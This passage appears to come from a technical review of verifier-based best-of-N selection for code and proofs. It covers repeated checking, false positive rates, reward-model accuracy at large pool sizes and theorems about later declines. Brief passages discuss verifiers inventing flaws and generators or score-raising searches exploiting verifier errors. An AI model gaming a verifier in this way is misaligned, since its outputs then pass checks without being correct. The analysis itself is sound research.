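Voting on answers doesn't work for computer programs, since two correct programs can look different. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write, judge and repair programs for competition problems. In each of up to 16 separate threads, the model writes a program and judges it eight times. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise the model picks one negative verdict at random and uses the reasoning behind it to write a new version. This repeats for up to 16 rounds. The system then submits the program with the most positive verdicts from any thread or round. Ties go to the earlier round, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to break a correct program.

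On 456 hard problems, accuracy was about 34% for a single program and 61% for the full system. One thread with repairs levelled off at about 55%, so the other threads added about 6 points. The system uses the verdicts both to guide repairs and to choose the final program, so this rise doesn't measure selection alone.

A separate test without repairs measured the effect of repeated verdicts alone. With eight programs per problem, going from one verdict to eight raised accuracy from about 43% to 48%, while coverage was about 54%. Conditional selection accuracy rose from roughly 80% to 89%. More verdicts helped for every number of programs tested, but a clear gap between accuracy and coverage remained. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier's ability limits selection more than the number of verdicts does. They tested at most eight verdicts, so more might still have helped somewhat.

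Training the model as a verifier raised the share of its accepted programs that were correct from about 78% to 89%. The model continued to accept about 96% of correct programs, so training mostly reduced false positives.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A proof has no final answer to vote on, and a proof with a true conclusion can still be invalid. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *VERITAS* (2026), one language model proved 55.7% of 244 competition theorems in Lean with one try each and 71.7% with five. Lean rejects every invalid proof, so best-of-N accuracy here equals coverage. Proofs in ordinary language need a learned verifier, and several recent systems check each proof dozens of times.

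Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so they also trained the model to judge whether the reported problems were real, which they call meta-verification. When they label new proofs automatically, a few confirmed reports of a serious flaw are enough to fail a proof, even if most checks miss the flaw. This rule avoids the weakness of majority voting in the made-up example, where wrong candidates pass 70% of their checks and so tend to win the vote.

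For the hardest problems, the system writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 highest-scoring proofs, rewrites them using the reported flaws, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. Very few flawed proofs can meet this requirement through random checking errors alone. A proof with an 80% chance of passing each check has less than a one in a million chance of passing all 64, and one with a 95% chance per check has about a 4% chance. But a flawed proof with a 99% chance of passing each check will pass all 64 about 53% of the time.

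Experts who graded the final proofs found that the system fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 4 of 6 from a Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws. This suggests that flawed proofs rarely pass repeated checks, though the evidence covers only 24 problems. The paper's curve shows scores from the team's own verifier rising as the limit on rewrites goes from zero to seven, so it doesn't settle how selection changes with N.

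Later systems follow a similar plan. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) starts with 128 proofs and checks each one 64 times, and *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) accepts a proof only after it passes repeated checks. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, added a separate, compute-heavy stage to select each final proof. Their system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal. Scores like this reflect rewriting as well as selection, so we can't tell from them how much the repeated checks contributed.

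Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) varied only the number of checks in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. With eight proofs for each of 60 problems, selection improved up to about 20 to 32 checks per proof and then levelled off. Combining different judges rarely beat the best single judge.

They also found errors that repeated checks didn't fix. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, all of them wrong, and accepted 7. Taking a majority vote over five checks didn't prevent these errors, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution. At this false positive rate, most accepted proofs are wrong when correct proofs are rare. If 1% of proofs are correct and the verifier accepts all of those along with 7 in 48 wrong ones, only about 6% of the accepted proofs are correct.

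Agreement between different models doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. To label training data for a proof verifier, *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept only proofs on which all five verdicts from three models agreed. People then checked samples from 30 groups of these proofs, divided by source and method of generation. The team discarded 12 of the groups because the unanimous verdicts matched human judgement too rarely.

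Checking a proof step by step gives a more mixed result. When Mahdavi and colleagues required every step to pass its own check, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs that were accepted fell from 79% to 36%. They count this as worse overall. It might be better for selecting from a large pool, because some correct proofs can pass even if the verifier rejects others, but they didn't test this.

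Only a few experiments measure how a learned verifier's selection changes with the number of candidate proofs. Yang and colleagues collected 48 human-graded proofs for each of 18 problems, and their trained 8-billion-parameter verifier selected proofs better than its base model did. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to label the steps of training proofs, then trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that reads only ordinary language. On 30 olympiad-level problems, it chose correct proofs more often than random selection did, and its selections improved as the number of candidate proofs grew. The same base model trained on PRM800K stayed close to chance.

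The largest pool of proofs comes from a preliminary test by Mahdavi and colleagues, who generated 256 proofs of one olympiad problem, used a knockout tournament to reduce them to 16, and checked each of those 32 times. The procedure selected a correct proof half the time.

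## How far do the rising curves rule out a later decline?

A curve that rises to its last measured point shows that larger pools helped up to that size, for the problems and generator tested. It is weak evidence about pools ten or a hundred times larger, because the candidates that would cause a decline can be too rare to affect the measurements.

### Two verifiers that agree, then part

Dorner and colleagues consider one problem, any verifier whose long-run accuracy on it is below 100%, and any pool size n. They prove that a second verifier exists with almost exactly the same accuracy at every pool size up to n, but whose accuracy eventually falls to zero. They also prove that a third exists that matches the first just as closely up to n and eventually reaches 100%.

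The proof only changes what happens at the very top of the ranking. Let δ be a tiny share of the wrong candidates, the ones with the highest scores. The failing verifier ranks them above every correct candidate, while the succeeding one ranks some correct candidates above all of them. Either change matters only if the pool contains at least one of these wrong candidates. With a solve rate of p, the chance of that is at most

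$$N(1-p)\,\delta$$

Suppose that, on every problem in the 1,860-sample test, one candidate in 186,000 were wrong but scored above all the correct ones. By this formula, these candidates would have lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. About five would have appeared among the test's 930,000 solutions. In pools of a million, the verifier would almost always select one of them.

In a hypothetical example, a generator solves a problem 10% of the time, and two verifiers score its candidate solutions. Both verifiers give 5% of candidates a high score, and 80% of those are correct. They give the rest a low score, and about 6% of those are correct. One candidate in 10,000 scores above all the others, and it is always correct with verifier A but always wrong with verifier B.

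| N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 10% | 35.9% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 92.6% | over 99.9% |
| Verifier B | 10% | 35.9% | 78.9% | 72.5% | 29.5% | under 0.1% |

At 100 candidates, both curves have risen steeply and differ by less than a percentage point, or four problems on a 500-problem benchmark. Dorner and colleagues found a milder case on a real GSM8K question, where several verifiers had nearly identical accuracy with up to three samples from a small Qwen3 generator but differed with more.

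The theorem shows what can happen on a single problem, but not how likely it is. A concave ROC curve would rule out a decline, although accuracy could still level off anywhere between its current value and 100%. But checking for concavity requires knowing the curve near the origin, where small pools give the least information.

One could instead estimate the score distributions from a small labelled sample and calculate what happens at larger N. Iyengar built a forecaster that does this. When the system submitted the highest-scored candidate, the forecaster did no better than a power law fitted to the early part of the curve.

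### Real scores for 10,000 answers per problem

Yano and colleagues ran the broadest test of large pools, using answers released by Brown and colleagues. These cover 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contests. Yano and colleagues scored all the answers with six reward models, four of them from the Skywork series. For each pool size, they drew 1,000 random pools and averaged the results.

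The table gives accuracy for four of the reward models. The last two columns cover only the cases where Yano and colleagues say accuracy declined.

| Reward model | N = 32 | 256 | 2,048 | 8,192 | Declining cases, N = 32 | Declining cases, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
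| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI 8B | 31.5% | 33.0% | 34.0% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

All four overall curves rise at every doubling from 32 to 8,192 candidates, but they flatten towards the end, and the last doubling adds between 0.1 and 0.5 points. So the selection accuracy of ordinary reward models that score whole answers can keep improving on average well past 1,860 candidates. Individual combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model varied more than these averages, and some of their curves fell. Curves for a fifth model, RAMO, fell particularly often.

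In the declining cases, accuracy fell for all four models while their overall accuracy rose. The paper doesn't explain exactly how those cases were selected. If they were selected because accuracy fell, that partly explains the very low figures at 8,192 samples. The cases show that declines happen, but not how common they are.

A larger reward model helped most in large pools. Among the three Skywork models in the table, the 8-billion-parameter one led the smallest by 0.9 points at 32 candidates and by 2.1 points at 8,192. The 4-billion-parameter model ended with almost the same accuracy as the smallest. Declines still occurred with the largest model, whose accuracy dropped below 5% in some cases.

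### Higher averages, wider spreads

Yano and colleagues also compared six reward models' scores for correct and wrong answers in three settings: GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, MATH with Llama-3-8B, and MATH with Pythia-12B, an older and weaker model. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 comparisons, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. The two exceptions were Skywork 4B in the two MATH settings, where the correct answers' scores varied more. Skywork 4B also had the mildest drop in the table above, which fits the theory, although each model's declining cases may involve different problems.

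In 71% of individual problems, correct answers also had the higher average score but wrong answers had the wider spread. With normally distributed scores, selection accuracy on all of these problems would eventually decline as samples increased.

Real scores are often lopsided, though, and best-of-N depends only on the upper end. On GSM8K, Skywork 8B's scores have a standard deviation of about 2.7 for wrong answers and 1.5 for correct ones. Both distributions have long lower tails, so part of the extra spread comes from low-scoring answers that best-of-N would never select. On MATH with Pythia-12B, the two spreads are almost equal, but wrong answers have the longer upper tail. The turnover estimate, which assumes normal scores, gives about 125 samples for GSM8K, which could be too pessimistic, and an impossibly large number for MATH, which could be too optimistic.

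*UniScale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another verifier. Across 105,840 samples from 210 questions, correct answers had an average score of 0.88, close to the maximum of 1, with a narrow spread of 0.18. The paper attributes high scores for wrong answers to random scatter rather than a systematic preference for them. That is good for average performance, but if the scatter gives some wrong answers the maximum score, they would still limit accuracy in large pools.

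### A rising average over falling problems

A made-up benchmark shows how much worse selection can get on some problems while overall accuracy rises. It has 100 problems in three groups:

- On 40 hard problems, the generator succeeds once in 200 tries, and the verifier always recognises a correct answer.
- On 30 easy problems, nearly every pool contains a correct answer, but one candidate in 1,000 is wrong and scores above everything else. Otherwise the verifier picks correctly.
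- On the other 30 problems, the generator never succeeds.

The expected number of correct submissions is:

| N | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems (40) | 2.0 | 15.8 | 39.7 | 40.0 |
| Easy problems (30) | 29.7 | 27.1 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Whole benchmark (100) | 31.7 | 42.9 | 50.8 | 40.0 |
| Conditional selection accuracy | 99% | 94% | 73% | 57% |

Up to 1,000 candidates, the benchmark curve rises by 19 points even though the system loses almost two-thirds of the easy problems. Gains on the hard problems mask this loss only while more samples still increase coverage of them. By 1,000 candidates, that coverage has almost no room left to grow, and the overall curve then falls by nearly 11 points.

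Conditional selection accuracy shows the problem much earlier because it falls from the start. Breaking results down by difficulty, which revealed the outcome-trained verifier's slight decline in the 2023 test, is even more informative.

### Right answers by wrong reasoning

In most of these curves, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the reasoning of such solutions line by line. The checkers ignored small slips that didn't affect the answer, but rejected solutions with missing steps, unjustified assumptions or misused theorems. One rejected solution assumed three values of a function without justification and still reached the right answer.

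They applied both kinds of grading to answers selected by a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 90 AIME problems. Accuracy generally rose with N under both, and the gap between them persisted. So in this test, lucky answers raised the curves but didn't create the upward trend. The evidence comes from older models and small sets of problems.

Grading by final answer could still distort the trend elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that a larger share of correct answers came from flawed solutions on harder benchmarks, and larger pools add mostly hard problems to those answered correctly. Suppose accuracy by final answer rises from 40% to 50%, while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rises from 10% to 30%. Accuracy counting only answers with sound reasoning would then fall from 36% to 35%.

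Lucky solutions raise coverage even more than selection accuracy, because a single one anywhere in the pool counts as success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy was smaller when people checked the reasoning, so some of the correct answers that verifiers seem to miss come from unsound reasoning.

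This grading may also hide part of a step-level verifier's advantage. The verifier's measured accuracy doesn't change when it ranks a sound solution above a lucky one with the same answer, and it falls when the verifier rejects a lucky solution and no other solution in the pool has the correct answer. This matters to someone who needs a proof and so can't accept a lucky solution, but not to someone who needs only a number.

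### Easy benchmarks and mild pressure

A decline can come later when accuracy on a benchmark is close to its ceiling. Suppose one in every 1,000 wrong candidates scores above every correct one. If the generator solves a problem half the time, that is one in 2,000 of all candidates, and a pool needs about 1,400 candidates to have an even chance of containing one. If the generator solves it 99% of the time, the pool needs about 69,000. As generators improve on an old benchmark, a verifier's curve can therefore look safer even though the verifier hasn't improved.

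That calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a stronger generator's mistakes are no more convincing than a weaker one's. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar confirmed earlier evidence that verifiers accept a larger share of the incorrect programs from stronger generators. For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar attributes this to the choice of acceptance threshold, so it need not affect best-of-N, which picks the highest score and uses no threshold.

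Best-of-N also tests a verifier only mildly, because it selects any given answer at most N times as often as the generator produces it. If the generator makes a particular mistake once in ten million samples, that mistake can be selected from at most 0.02% of pools of 1,860, however highly the verifier scores it. A search that keeps rewriting candidates to raise their scores has no such limit. The 1,860-sample test and Gemini's self-verification test both chose among independently sampled candidates, so neither shows how well its verifier would work in such a search.

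Searches guided by a verifier give mixed results. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, these searches fell behind plain sampling as the number of solutions grew. Wang and colleagues tested two tree searches guided by a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 100 MATH problems, and accuracy generally rose.

Training a generator to satisfy the verifier is even more demanding. Dorner and colleagues consider a generator rewarded only for passing a score threshold and penalised for moving away from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the distribution of its answers approaches that of sampling from the original generator until the verifier accepts an answer. With a strict enough threshold, accuracy then approaches the long-run limit of best-of-N. A verifier that works well with 1,860 candidates could therefore still be a poor training signal.

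### When the measured range is enough

The theorem is about predicting accuracy beyond the measured range, so it doesn't matter to someone who will never draw more samples than the test did. A user who plans to draw 64 candidates per question can measure accuracy at 64 on similar labelled problems, and a decline at 10,000 would not affect them.

Cost usually keeps users within such a range. With Gemini's full checking procedure, 2,000 candidates would have cost about $6,500 per AIME question. In Yano and colleagues' data, doubling the candidates from 4,096 to 8,192 added at most half a point, and few users would pay for that even if they knew the curve would keep rising.

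A stopping rule that needs no labels also gives some protection to users who do sample heavily. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores of the answers drawn so far and treat the higher-scoring group as correct. If the lower group has the wider spread, they stop sampling once the pool reaches the estimated turnover point. With a budget of 8,192 candidates, the rule used 21% to 32% fewer samples for the four reward models in the table and changed overall accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 points.

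The rule helped the declining cases less. With the smallest Skywork model, it raised their accuracy at the full budget from 3.7% to 7.9%, half their accuracy with 32 candidates. A fixed limit of 32 would have been better for those cases but would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 5 points.

A measured range also applies only to the conditions of the test. A new generator or harder questions can change both the solve rate and the scores the verifier gives wrong answers, so accuracy may decline at a pool size that was safe before.
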